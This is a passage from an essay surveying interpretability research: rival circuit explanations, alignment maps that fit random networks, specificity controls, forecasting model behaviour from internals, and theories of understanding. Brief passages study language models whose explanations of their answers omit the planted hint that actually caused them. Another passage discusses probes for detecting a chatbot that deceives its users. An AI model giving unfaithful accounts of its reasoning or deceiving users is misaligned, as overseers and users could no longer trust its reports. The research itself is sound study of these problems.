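Méloux and colleagues' results are strong evidence that the usual criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, but they do not show how many rivals a mechanism in a large language model will have. A large model has many more parts that could duplicate one another, but a behaviour with thousands of possible outputs should rule out more wrong explanations than a function of two yes-or-no inputs, which has only four cases to get right.

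### Algorithms that fit random networks

To compare an algorithm with a network, a researcher needs an alignment map, which is a rule for reading the algorithm's variables from the network's activations and writing new values back. Most studies use linear maps, which match each variable to certain directions in activation space. The definition of causal abstraction does not require linear maps, and in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what happens without that restriction.

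They proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm that solves a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that solves it, under four further conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

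The idea behind the result is that if a layer's activations still determine the whole input, a complicated enough map can calculate any variable from them. It can then look up new activations that make the later layers give whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map therefore performs the computation that the researcher credits to the network. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

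They then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a small network received four items and had to output whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" had the same truth value. One candidate algorithm computed the two equalities separately and then compared them. With linear maps, this algorithm matched the network much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored the two results. With non-linear maps, it matched almost perfectly in every layer, so the match no longer suggested a location. The most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy even when the network had random weights.

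The other main task used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. A text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and breaks off just before saying whom Kristi gave something to. The model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. They also aligned it, less accurately, with fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly from the start of training.

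These experiments go beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task. However, when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, its accuracy was low on sentences with different names, so it had not learned a general way to find the order of the names. Testing on new names would therefore have exposed a false mechanism that passed a test on new sentences with familiar names.

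*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* summarises the paper by Sutter and colleagues as a proof that existing causal abstraction methods can produce explanations for random networks. This summary is too broad, because the theorem does not cover linear maps, which most existing work uses. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance fairly closely. But Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of a task. A researcher who uses a linear map needs a reason to think that the network stores the relevant variables linearly.

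### The difficulty of searching for circuits

If researchers could list all the circuits for a behaviour in a large network, they could at least see how much the rival circuits differ. Trying every subset of neurons is impractical, because even a network of 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether a better method could avoid such an exhaustive search.

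In one problem studied by Adolfi and colleagues, the searcher is given a network, a single input and a maximum size, and must find a circuit no larger than this that produces the network's output for that input, or report that none exists. Many versions of the problem are NP-hard, so unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Limiting the number of layers does not remove the difficulty. For the hard versions, Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of efficient approximation.

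Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is one of the easier problems. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it, though it may also contain neurons that do nothing useful. To find one for a single input, a researcher can put the neurons in any order and remove them one after another. The whole network reproduces its own output and an empty circuit normally does not, so at some point removing one more neuron must break the behaviour. The researcher can find that point among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range in which it lies. A different order may give a different circuit.

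Adolfi and colleagues also distinguish local circuits, which match the network on known inputs, from global circuits, which match it on every possible input. They argue that this difference helps explain why a circuit can look faithful in an experiment and fail elsewhere.

These results apply to the hardest cases of multi-layer perceptrons, a type of network that is also a component of most language models. Trained networks may be easier to analyse, and methods without guarantees may often find good circuits. But a researcher who uses such a method usually won't know whether her circuit is the smallest or how many others would have done as well.

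### From rival explanations to scepticism

These findings suggest an argument that researchers seldom know a network's mechanism:

1. To know the mechanism of a behaviour, a researcher must have evidence that favours it over every incompatible rival.
2. For most behaviours, several incompatible mechanisms pass the tests that researchers use.
3. Researchers have no other evidence that favours one of these mechanisms over the rest.
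4. Therefore, researchers do not know the mechanisms of most behaviours.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is open to question. The best evidence for premise 2 comes from very small networks and from alignment maps that are more flexible than usual. Also, some apparent rivals are compatible with each other. In the task with four items, one of Sutter and colleagues' algorithms works out both equalities before comparing them, while another works out only the first equality separately and treats the rest as a single step. Any network that follows the more detailed algorithm also follows the less detailed one.

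One response is to limit which explanations are allowed, so that fewer rivals pass. Allowing only linear maps excludes most of the alignments in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, and preferring simpler explanations excludes circuits with useless parts. But these restrictions are hard to justify. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a search limited to linear maps will miss the true mechanism and may select a false one. A preference for simplicity cannot decide between equally simple rivals, such as A and B. It can also favour the wrong answer, since the network in that example uses both, and an explanation with only one is simpler. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts such restrictions but recommends that researchers report them, so that readers can see which conclusions come from the data and which from the choice of candidates.

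Richer interventions challenge premise 3. Setting A and B to 1 separately ruled out every wrong circuit, and a single interchange intervention distinguished two descriptions of the bracket classifier. If one explanation correctly predicts the result of every intervention, further interventions can rule out its rivals but cannot add new ones. But researchers don't know beforehand which interventions will separate the rivals in a large network, especially when a backup pathway operates only in some contexts. They also need to restrict the alignment maps, because the theorem guarantees that some unrestricted map will pass every interchange intervention.

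Another reply is to reject premise 1 and count the equivalence class itself as what is known. In the example with A and B, a researcher who has only watched the unaltered network should report that A alone, B alone or both together would account for its behaviour. This is knowledge, because it rules out a network that needs neither part. It is enough for forecasting the unaltered network, since all three circuits predict the same behaviour there. But an engineer who wants to stop the behaviour needs to know whether removing A would be enough. Members of an equivalence class may also predict different outputs for new inputs, as the two descriptions of the bracket classifier do for ")(".

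*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers the concern that this last reply gives up on finding the true mechanism. It argues that even someone who believes that a network has one true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, so identifiability matters to them too. Together, the replies defeat the general conclusion but not a narrower one. A researcher who has one circuit that passes a faithfulness test, or one algorithm with high interchange-intervention accuracy, does not yet know that it is the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues had a stronger case for their account of modular addition because it also matched the network's weights, its intermediate activations and the effects of several kinds of alteration.

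### Claims and the words that make them

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by claiming no more than their methods support. Loosely defined terms make this harder. Joshi and colleagues point out that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" may refer to different quantities in different papers, or depend on different kinds of intervention, so readers struggle to compare the results.

Joshi and colleagues also describe how researchers repeatedly make claims that need stronger evidence than their methods provide. Often the claim is about interventions or counterfactuals, but the evidence is purely associational. This mismatch matters in practice because interventions that seem effective on a benchmark frequently fail on different kinds of input.

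Claims that exceed their evidence typically involve the methods from earlier sections. A sparse autoencoder gives one sparse way to reconstruct a model's activations, but researchers may write as though it had found the unique set of concepts that the model uses. A written description of a feature may predict when the feature is active without showing that it corresponds to the concept named. Researchers may also call a circuit the key mediator of a behaviour when they have shown only that ablating the circuit changes that behaviour on certain prompts.

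The verb in a claim often determines which evidence it needs.

| Verb | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "predicts" | Correct forecasts on fresh inputs, better than a simple baseline | Why the forecasts succeed |
| "carries information about" | A probe that works on fresh data and beats suitable controls | Whether the model uses the information |
| "affects" | An alteration that changes the behaviour more than comparable alterations elsewhere | What the part does, and whether the model normally uses it this way |
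| "is necessary for" | Removing the part stops the behaviour in the stated range of cases | Whether the part is enough by itself, and what it contributes |
| "mediates" | A change in the input alters the part. Transferring that alteration alone reproduces the effect on the output, and blocking it reduces the effect | Whether other routes also carry the effect |
| "computes" | The result is not already available in the part's inputs, and altering those inputs changes its output as the proposed calculation implies | How later parts use the result |
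| "is the mechanism of" | Tested accounts of the parts and their connections, with incompatible rivals ruled out | Behaviour outside the tested range |

The difference between "mediates" and "computes" is easy to miss. Suppose an earlier layer of a language model computes whether the subject is plural, and a later component only passes the result on. Patching the later component may change "is" to "are", so it mediates the subject's effect on the verb even though it does not compute whether the subject is plural.

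A claim can also cover more cases than its evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answered a harmful request. A researcher may find a change to its activations that would have made it refuse. This finding supports a claim about that one run, but without a broader account of how the model works, it does not show that the same change would make the chatbot refuse other requests.

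### A control for each variable

Even the word "affects" can mislead if a researcher does not check what caused the effect. An alteration may change a model's output because of the information it carries, or only because almost any alteration of that size would do so. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a control that is specific to the variable in the claim. The control should resemble the real intervention in every other relevant respect, as far as possible, but contain no information about that variable. The evidence for the claim is then

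specificity = Δ(real intervention) − Δ(control intervention),

where Δ is the size of the effect on a chosen measure of the output.

Eftekharizadeh tested the proposal on explanations that language models give of their own answers. Each model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, this sentence raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, so it was clearly a cause of their answers. But when the models explained their choices, they rarely attributed them to the expert, doing so in at most 1.8% of cases for three of the four models in the study and in 6.4% for the other. When writing an explanation, a model might use the expert's choice without mentioning it, or it might make up a reason from the answer alone.

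Researchers commonly offer three kinds of internal evidence on such a question, and Eftekharizadeh pairs each with a control.

| Evidence | Another possible reason for it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | These components matter for producing any fluent text | Equally important components of the same kind and layer |
| Activations patched from the answering run change the explanation run | Any activations from another run would change it | Activations from a run in which the expert names a different wrong option |
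| A direction in the activations reveals which option the expert named | The model does not use this information | A direction fitted in the same way after shuffling the labels |

In the three models of the main analysis, every apparent success failed its control. One direction predicted the named option very well (R² = 0.95), and altering the activations along it had the largest effect in the study. The effect was consistently larger than that of a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted to shuffled labels, which should contain no information about the expert's choice, reproduced 61% to 76% of it.

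Eftekharizadeh fixed the methods and decision rules before examining the final test data, so that nobody could keep trying new layers or directions until one worked. By design, an intervention that fails its control shows only that the claim is "not established", not that it is false, because the model may use the information in another layer or in a form that the intervention missed. The shuffled control could also be too strict if its direction overlapped with the real one, since the subtraction would then remove part of a genuine effect.

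Passing the control is not enough either. The fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control interventions changed its activations by different amounts. Changing which option the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, so the model may have been responding to the agreement rather than the option. Eftekharizadeh reports both alternative explanations alongside the success and leaves the standard unchanged.

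## How prediction and mechanism bear on each other

Predictive, correlational and causal knowledge do not form a ladder, because a researcher can have causal knowledge of a model without being able to predict its behavior. Complete causal knowledge would provide the other two kinds, but in practice researchers know only some parts of a mechanism, for some inputs, and this may not be enough for a forecast.

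Someone who fully understands a mechanism may still have to run it to learn its result. For example, one procedure halves a whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. The procedure takes 10 steps from 26, 111 steps from 27 and 18 steps from 28. Nobody knows a general formula for the number of steps, so even people who fully understand the procedure have to carry it out. Similarly, someone who knew a language model's whole mechanism might have to run the model to find out what it would write.

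### Forecasting a classifier's rule from its attention

Li and colleagues tested whether a researcher can predict how a bracket classifier will treat unfamiliar strings from how it processes familiar ones. Their 270 classifiers had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training. They trained 15 copies of each combination with different random seeds. Every classifier got at least 99% of familiar strings right.

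The researchers then gave each classifier 1,000 strings that pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule. A classifier that counts should accept them all, and one that checks nesting should reject them all. Sixty-six classifiers accepted every string, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, including three that rejected every one. Another 18 accepted any string that began with "(". They cannot have used this shortcut for familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones.

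To forecast these differences, Li and colleagues looked at attention. When a classifier reaches the marker at the end of a string, each head divides its attention among the earlier symbols. A position is a violation if the string up to and including it has more closing brackets than opening ones. Some heads separate violations from non-violations, either by giving every violation more attention than every non-violation or by giving every violation less. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

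Nearly all of these heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always favours violations. A sign-matching head favours them only if the last symbol is a violation, and otherwise favours the other positions.

| String | Violations | Positions a violation-detecting head favours | Positions a sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| "()))" (familiar) | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| ")(((" (familiar) | 1 | 1 | 2, 3 and 4 |
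| "())(" (unfamiliar) | 3 | 3 | 1, 2 and 4 |

Either type of head is some evidence that the network tracks nesting, so the researchers expected classifiers with such heads to follow the nesting rule, and most did. Among the 180 classifiers with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. The absence of such a head was less informative, because about a third of the classifiers that rejected more than half had none.

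A stricter test used 150 randomly chosen classifiers to develop the forecasts and the other 120 to check them. The researchers compared forecasts based on the hierarchical heads with forecasts based on simpler attention statistics, such as the largest weight a head gives any symbol, and on the training settings alone. They then repeated the test on classifiers whose combination of depth and weight decay was missing from the development group. The table gives the AUROC for identifying classifiers that follow the nesting rule, where 0.5 is chance.

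| Basis for the forecast | Familiar training settings | Unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simpler attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who has already seen many classifiers trained in the same way does not need to look inside a new one, because its settings are the best predictor. When the combination of settings is new, they are almost useless as a predictor, but attention is still fairly informative. The 0.85 for hierarchical heads is also partly due to depth, since one-layer classifiers never had these heads and never learned the nesting rule.

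### Heads that forecast a rule without carrying it out

One explanation for these forecasts is that hierarchical heads check nesting. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols. A network can in principle still check nesting this way, but it cannot use hierarchical attention patterns to do so.

The change made classifiers with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less closely, as one would expect if those heads helped to apply it. Classifiers with sign-matching heads followed the rule more closely without those heads, even though having them was a good predictor that a classifier followed the rule. The researchers found the same result when they altered one head at a time and when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

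For this comparison, the researchers sorted heads by what they did on unfamiliar strings, but the forecasts used heads sorted by what they did on familiar ones. When the researchers sorted the heads by familiar strings here too, removing either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. The two sortings differ partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. The experiment therefore shows that a head can predict a rule and suppress it, but not that the heads used for the forecasts generally did so.

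The same experiment shows how knowing only part of a mechanism can lead to wrong predictions. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the sizes of the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that the heads hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

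A second experiment used 79 small language models that turn statements into questions. In the training examples, such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the first auxiliary verb is also the main one. A model could therefore learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main auxiliary to the front. The two rules produce different questions from the sentence "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

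The researchers looked for heads in the first three layers that put more than a fifth of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had at least one such head. The reported figures imply that about 45 of these 59 mostly moved the main auxiliary in unfamiliar sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 models without one. The AUROC was 0.76, so the heads were a useful but far from certain sign of how a model would handle unfamiliar sentences.

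Removing these heads changed the models' average performance on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point and left their performance on familiar ones perfect. This is a cleaner case of forecasting without a known causal role, because the researchers removed the same heads they had used for the forecasts. The heads may still contribute in the intact models, with other parts compensating when they are removed. Li and colleagues warn that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

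### Forecasting mistakes from causal variables

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried instead to predict whether one model's answer to a particular question is right. They mainly used the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks for which earlier researchers had proposed at least part of a mechanism. In one task, the model judges whether an item's price lies between two limits. The proposed mechanism compares the price with each limit and then combines the results.

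The researchers first used distributed alignment search to find the activations that hold such intermediate results on familiar prompts. They then altered the prompts in ways that should not matter, such as by adding typos or replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. These changes lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. The task was to tell which of the model's answers were wrong without using the correct answers.

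Their first method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the intermediate result that the mechanism requires. Suppose the model reads "Juana and Kristi went to the shop. Kristi gave a drink to" and continues with "Juana". According to the proposed mechanism, the model first works out whether the answer is the first or the second name, and then supplies that name. The researcher can test this as follows:

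1. She saves the activations that should hold "first" for this sentence.
2. She takes a sentence that the model has already completed correctly, such as "Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to", where the answer is the second name, "Anna".
3. She inserts the saved activations into the run on that sentence. If they really hold "first", the model should now answer "Tom".
4. She repeats this with other sentences. If k is the number of sentences, the score is

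score = (number of sentences with the expected answer)/k.

A high score suggests that the model reached "Juana" by its usual method, so the researcher forecasts that the answer is right. If the score is low, the model may have reached "Juana" in some other way, and she has less reason to trust it. Here she takes "first" from the model's own answer, so she can miss a mistake, because a model that wrongly computes "first" and then follows it consistently will still get a high score.

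The second method, value probing, needs far less computation. The researcher trains a probe on the same activations to distinguish the possible intermediate results, here "first" and "second". If the probe gives a new sentence probabilities v₁, …, vₘ for the m possible results, the score is the largest of them. When the activations clearly match one result, as with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, she predicts a correct answer. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 suggest that the model has not arrived at one result, so she expects more mistakes. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which may be rare or expensive to collect.

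Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its own words, and with ordinary probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. They placed some probes at the end of the prompt, a common choice that requires no knowledge of the mechanism, and others on the causal variables. The table gives the AUROC of the best variant of each method on one altered version of each task.

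| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Probe on causal variables | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Repeated names, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
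| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered tests, but confidence beat it by 0.931 to 0.860 when the prompts in the instruction task were longer. How the output was scored also mattered. A simpler version of counterfactual simulation, which compares the first few words of the output instead of extracting the answer, scored only 0.624 in the test with a different currency, about the same as confidence.

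Knowledge of the mechanism mattered much less on familiar prompts. On the price task, the probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. A comparison on familiar prompts alone would therefore have favored the probe, even though its score fell to 0.627 when the currency changed.

Comparing identical probes in different places is a fairer test of how much the choice of activations matters. Averaged over the ten altered tests, ordinary probes scored 0.78 on causal variables, 0.71 at the end of the prompt and 0.68 on activations outside the proposed mechanism. The advantage of causal variables over the end of the prompt came from the price, name and factual-recall tasks, with essentially none in the exam and instruction tasks, whose mechanisms researchers know only in part. Huang and colleagues also point out that the end of the prompt sometimes lies on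 the causal path, in which case the two probes read similar information.

Activations with higher interchange-intervention accuracy generally gave better forecasts of whether the model's answer was right, but this relationship disappeared as that accuracy approached 100%. Some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but were poor predictors, probably because the model computes these early results correctly even when it later makes a mistake. For example, it might always read a price correctly but sometimes compare it incorrectly with a limit. A researcher who knew only how the model reads prices would know part of the mechanism but be unable to forecast the model's errors.

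### Why the two studies are compatible

Li and colleagues found that heads with no helpful causal role can predict behaviour, while Huang and colleagues found that causal variables predict it better. These findings are compatible because the studies compare different things. The bracket study compares many networks, and training can give a network both a rule and a head that may indicate the rule's presence without helping to apply it. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be by-products of learning the nesting rule, or may be useful heads that malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

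The language-model study compares many answers from one network. If an answer depends on an intermediate result, a failure to compute that result is a likely source of mistakes, so it makes sense to check for one. A feature that merely accompanies correct answers on familiar prompts may not accompany them on new ones.

The claim that a feature can forecast behaviour without producing it is compatible with the claim that features that do produce it tend to forecast better after a change. Probes outside the proposed mechanism averaged 0.68, well above chance, which suggests that both claims are true. The bracket results conflict with a stronger claim by Huang and colleagues, that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. A safer conclusion is that a feature is less likely to stop predicting the behaviour if the model uses it.

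Knowledge at a higher level therefore guarantees knowledge at the lower levels only when it is complete. A researcher with partial knowledge may be able to predict a classifier's rule from a head that does not apply it, or may know what a variable does and still be unable to predict the model's answer. She has to test her predictions and her causal claims separately.

### Predictions that stay true under intervention

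Some statisticians and machine-learning researchers regard a causal explanation as a prediction that stays true when somebody intervenes. *Trading places*, an essay by the neuroscientist Samuel Gershman in The Transmitter, illustrates this with L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by increasing dopamine in the brain. The drug can also cause headaches, so a program might learn to predict from headaches whether a patient's Parkinson's symptoms will ease. If patients then take a painkiller, their headaches disappear but their Parkinson's symptoms are still relieved, and the program's predictions fail.

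Suppose, to make this concrete, that half of a group of patients take the drug, and that all of them get both relief and a headache, while the others get neither. Headaches predict relief perfectly. Once everybody has taken a painkiller, nobody has a headache, so the program predicts relief for nobody and is wrong about half of the group. The rule that the drug brings relief is still right about everyone. In symbols, if y is the outcome, x its direct causes and e the circumstances, then

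p(y | x, e) = p(y | x)

for every e that doesn't interfere with y itself or with the way x produces it.

Gershman accepts that invariance of this kind may be necessary for causation, but objects that it does not by itself reveal a mechanism. To find the mechanism, researchers have to measure and manipulate the system's components. For example, doctors could confirm the drug rule in every hospital without learning that dopamine is involved.

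The bracket classifiers support the objection. "The verdict depends on nesting" is an invariant prediction both for a network that keeps a running tally and for one that deletes "()" pairs. Researchers therefore can't tell the two networks apart by editing the string, though they could by intervening on the activations. They learn more about the mechanism from an invariant prediction when their interventions cover more of the network's interior, but they then have to do the work that Gershman describes.

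Testing for invariance can also mislead, because a true cause can predict poorly if its effect is described wrongly. In the study by Li and colleagues, training settings stopped predicting the rule when the combination of settings was new, while hierarchical heads remained more reliable predictors. Yet the settings certainly influence the rule, since weight decay made counting more common in classifiers with one or three layers and nesting more common in those with two. The forecasts from settings probably failed because a simple formula fitted to some combinations could not capture this reversal. A researcher relying on the invariance test alone might wrongly conclude that the heads were the cause and the settings were not.

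### Success on proxy tasks

If forecasts can succeed without a mechanism, perhaps researchers should judge their work by its results and worry less about mechanisms. In 2025 Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, argued for a pragmatic approach of this sort with a different group of colleagues. According to Joshi and colleagues' description of the approach, researchers should choose proxy tasks on which success would mean progress towards their ultimate goal, then judge a method by its results on those tasks rather than by internal measures such as how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations.

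This addresses a real problem, since autoencoder features from random networks can get good description scores. Among the approach's successes, Joshi and colleagues mention concepts that were extracted from a chess program and helped grandmasters improve, and probes that accurately predict whether a statement is true.

They reply that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations for that success under which the method would fail at the real goal. Suppose a company wants to detect when a chatbot deceives its users. As a proxy, its engineers instruct the chatbot to lie in half of the test conversations and train a probe to recognise the lies. The probe may have learned to recognise either lying or the instruction to lie. Either would give a perfect score on the proxy, but a probe that recognises only the instruction would miss a chatbot that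 deceives users without being told to.

Probes built on sparse autoencoders have failed when the inputs changed, which Joshi and colleagues treat as a problem of identifiability. In their view, the training examples were not enough to determine which features would keep working. They accept that methods without guarantees of identifiability may be good enough for exploration, but not where safety depends on knowing when a method will fail.

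The reply is convincing about conclusions that go beyond the proxy, but it does not show that researchers must always find the mechanism. The engineers could find a case where the chatbot ignores an instruction to lie, and check whether the probe still signals a lie. That would separate the two explanations without explaining how the chatbot produces its answers. Likewise, someone who wants to know whether a bracket classifier counts brackets can give it ")(". Mechanistic evidence is most useful when people cannot run the decisive test, for example because the dangerous situation is rare or they have not thought of it.

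Philosophers have a similar dispute about science in general. Realists hold that the concepts in successful theories, such as quarks or gravity, refer to things that exist and act on the world. Instrumentalists think the purpose of a theory is to predict what people can observe, whether or not its concepts refer to anything real. Some philosophers of mind take this view of beliefs and desires, which may help us predict what a person will do even if nothing in the brain corresponds to them.

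Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist. They treat hierarchical structure as part of a scientific model of the network, and are satisfied if it leads to correct predictions. They compare their method with studies that link inherited traits, such as red hair and tolerance of painkillers, without altering any genes. They also note that experiments on genes can mislead. Editing a gene with the tool CRISPR can activate a tumour-suppressing protein, so researchers unintentionally select cells in which this protein works badly.

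A well-known argument for realism is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. The sign-matching heads give a small reason for caution about this argument. The hypothesis that such heads apply the nesting rule would have led to many successful forecasts, even though it is false for heads that suppress the rule. A realist could reply that the forecasts succeeded because the heads were traces of a real rule that the whole network followed.

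Instrumentalists still need interventions. The same hypothesis wrongly predicts the effect of removing the heads, and that effect is as observable as a verdict on a string. An instrumentalist who only wants to forecast verdicts can ignore this failure, but not one who also wants to change the network. Joshi and colleagues take a position between the two camps, treating identifiability as a question of which structure the evidence can recover, not which entities exist.

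### Measuring what explanations add

Douglas argued that explanations should help people make new predictions. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on explanations that AI research agents wrote for planned changes to a machine-learning system, such as giving it more detailed information about molecular structure. A language model forecast how much each change would help or harm the system's performance. It made forecasts from a description of the experiment alone, from the description and the agent's explanation, and from the description and an explanation taken from another experiment.

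If E is the average forecasting error, the two quantities of interest are

gain over the description = E(description only) − E(own explanation),

gain from a matching explanation = E(borrowed explanation) − E(own explanation).

An explanation is credited if both are positive. The researchers collected forecasts for 336 cases before anyone looked at the outcomes. In 72 of these cases, the system had to predict the results of laboratory tests on chemicals, and the forecasts were of the change in its AUROC.

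| Information given to the forecaster | Average error | Average gap between two forecasts of the same case |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.0206 | 0.0100 |
| Description and own explanation | 0.0204 | 0.0036 |
| Description and borrowed explanation | 0.0202 | 0.0041 |

The explanations made repeated forecasts agree much more closely but barely changed their accuracy. When another language model made the forecasts from the same material, the explanations again increased agreement, but the average error rose from 0.0182 to 0.0202. Judging the explanations by how consistent the forecasts became would have greatly overrated them.

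The comparison with borrowed explanations is less informative here because they came from the same experiment with a different random seed, so they may have been almost as relevant as the originals. In a separate group of 120 cases, the borrowed explanations concerned a different change. The forecaster had lower error on one measure with matching explanations than with these borrowed ones, but its gain over the description alone remained uncertain. The agents were also optimistic in these cases, predicting an improvement in 109 of the 111 explanations that clearly stated a direction. These 111 predictions were right 58.6% of the time, compared with 57.7% for always predicting improvement.

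The forecaster could use a good explanation. In another test, with 40 artificial tasks, Ning and colleagues wrote notes for the forecaster that gave the true form of the relationship in the data. These notes reduced the average error from 6.4 to 3.8 percentage points, while false notes raised it to 8.2. However, the true notes contained an unusually strong clue, so the forecaster might not have noticed a subtler one.

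These results concern explanations of experiments, but the same design could test explanations of a network's interior. A researcher could ask people to forecast a model's answers, giving one group an account of one of the model's circuits, a second group no account, and a third an account of a different circuit. Ning and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Harry Mayne and others in which language models' explanations of their own answers did help to predict the models' behaviour.

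A competition that began in 2026 sets a similar test for methods that look inside models (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*). Entrants receive a difficult mathematics problem, a language model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as new variable names or irrelevant extra information. Their program must predict whether the model will still solve the problem after the change. The organisers can check the predictions because mathematicians have rewritten the problems as templates that generate many variants.

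Such changes can sharply reduce a model's success rate. In examples that the organisers chose, GPT-5.2 solved one problem every time in its original form but 60% of the time after rewording, and typing errors cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on another problem from 60% to 30%.

Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on a sample of the data, using a model with 8 billion weights. A probe on the activations forecast correctly 58% of the time, and a method based on signs of the model's confidence 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures are uncertain by several percentage points, and the probe's lead over guessing is small. The competition's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, lists a workshop on 11 December 2026.

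The competition's rules also allow methods that use only a model's outputs, so a winning entry might forecast failures well without revealing anything about mechanisms. To find out whether knowledge of a model's internals helps, the organisers will have to compare the best entries that use it with the best that do not.

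## Whether benchmark performance alone can count as understanding

Someone who won the AIMO Interpretability Challenge using only a model's outputs might still not understand the model. Similarly, a model that scores highly in mathematics may not understand it, and scientists who use an accurate model may not understand the phenomena it predicts. Whether any of them understands depends partly on what counts as understanding.

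### Four theories of understanding

Suppose a pupil has memorised the right answers to fifty questions about gas in a sealed can. She knows, for instance, that heating the can raises the pressure. Philosophers disagree about what else she needs in order to understand why it does.

Stephen Grimm thinks that understanding requires knowledge of causes or, more broadly, of what depends on what, so knowing many separate facts is not enough. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes his view, someone trying to understand a gas needs something like a map of its temperature, volume and pressure that lets her work out how changing one would affect the others.

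Kareem Khalifa thinks that to understand why heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure, a person has to know a correct explanation, such as that heat makes the molecules move faster, so they strike the walls harder and more often. He thinks this takes no special ability beyond those involved in ordinary knowledge. Bradford Skow considers knowing an explanation too low a standard. A person may know that litmus paper turned red because somebody dipped it in acid, without knowing how acid does this. Skow denies that this person understands why the paper turned red. Grimm objects that such a strict standard would rule out most everyday understanding. People seem to understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, even if they know nothing of the chemistry.

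The disagreement is less sharp if understanding comes in degrees. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses a scale from Khalifa that runs from minimal understanding, through everyday understanding and that of a typical scientist, to an ideal limit. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round has some understanding of the orbit, but not enough for an astrophysics seminar.

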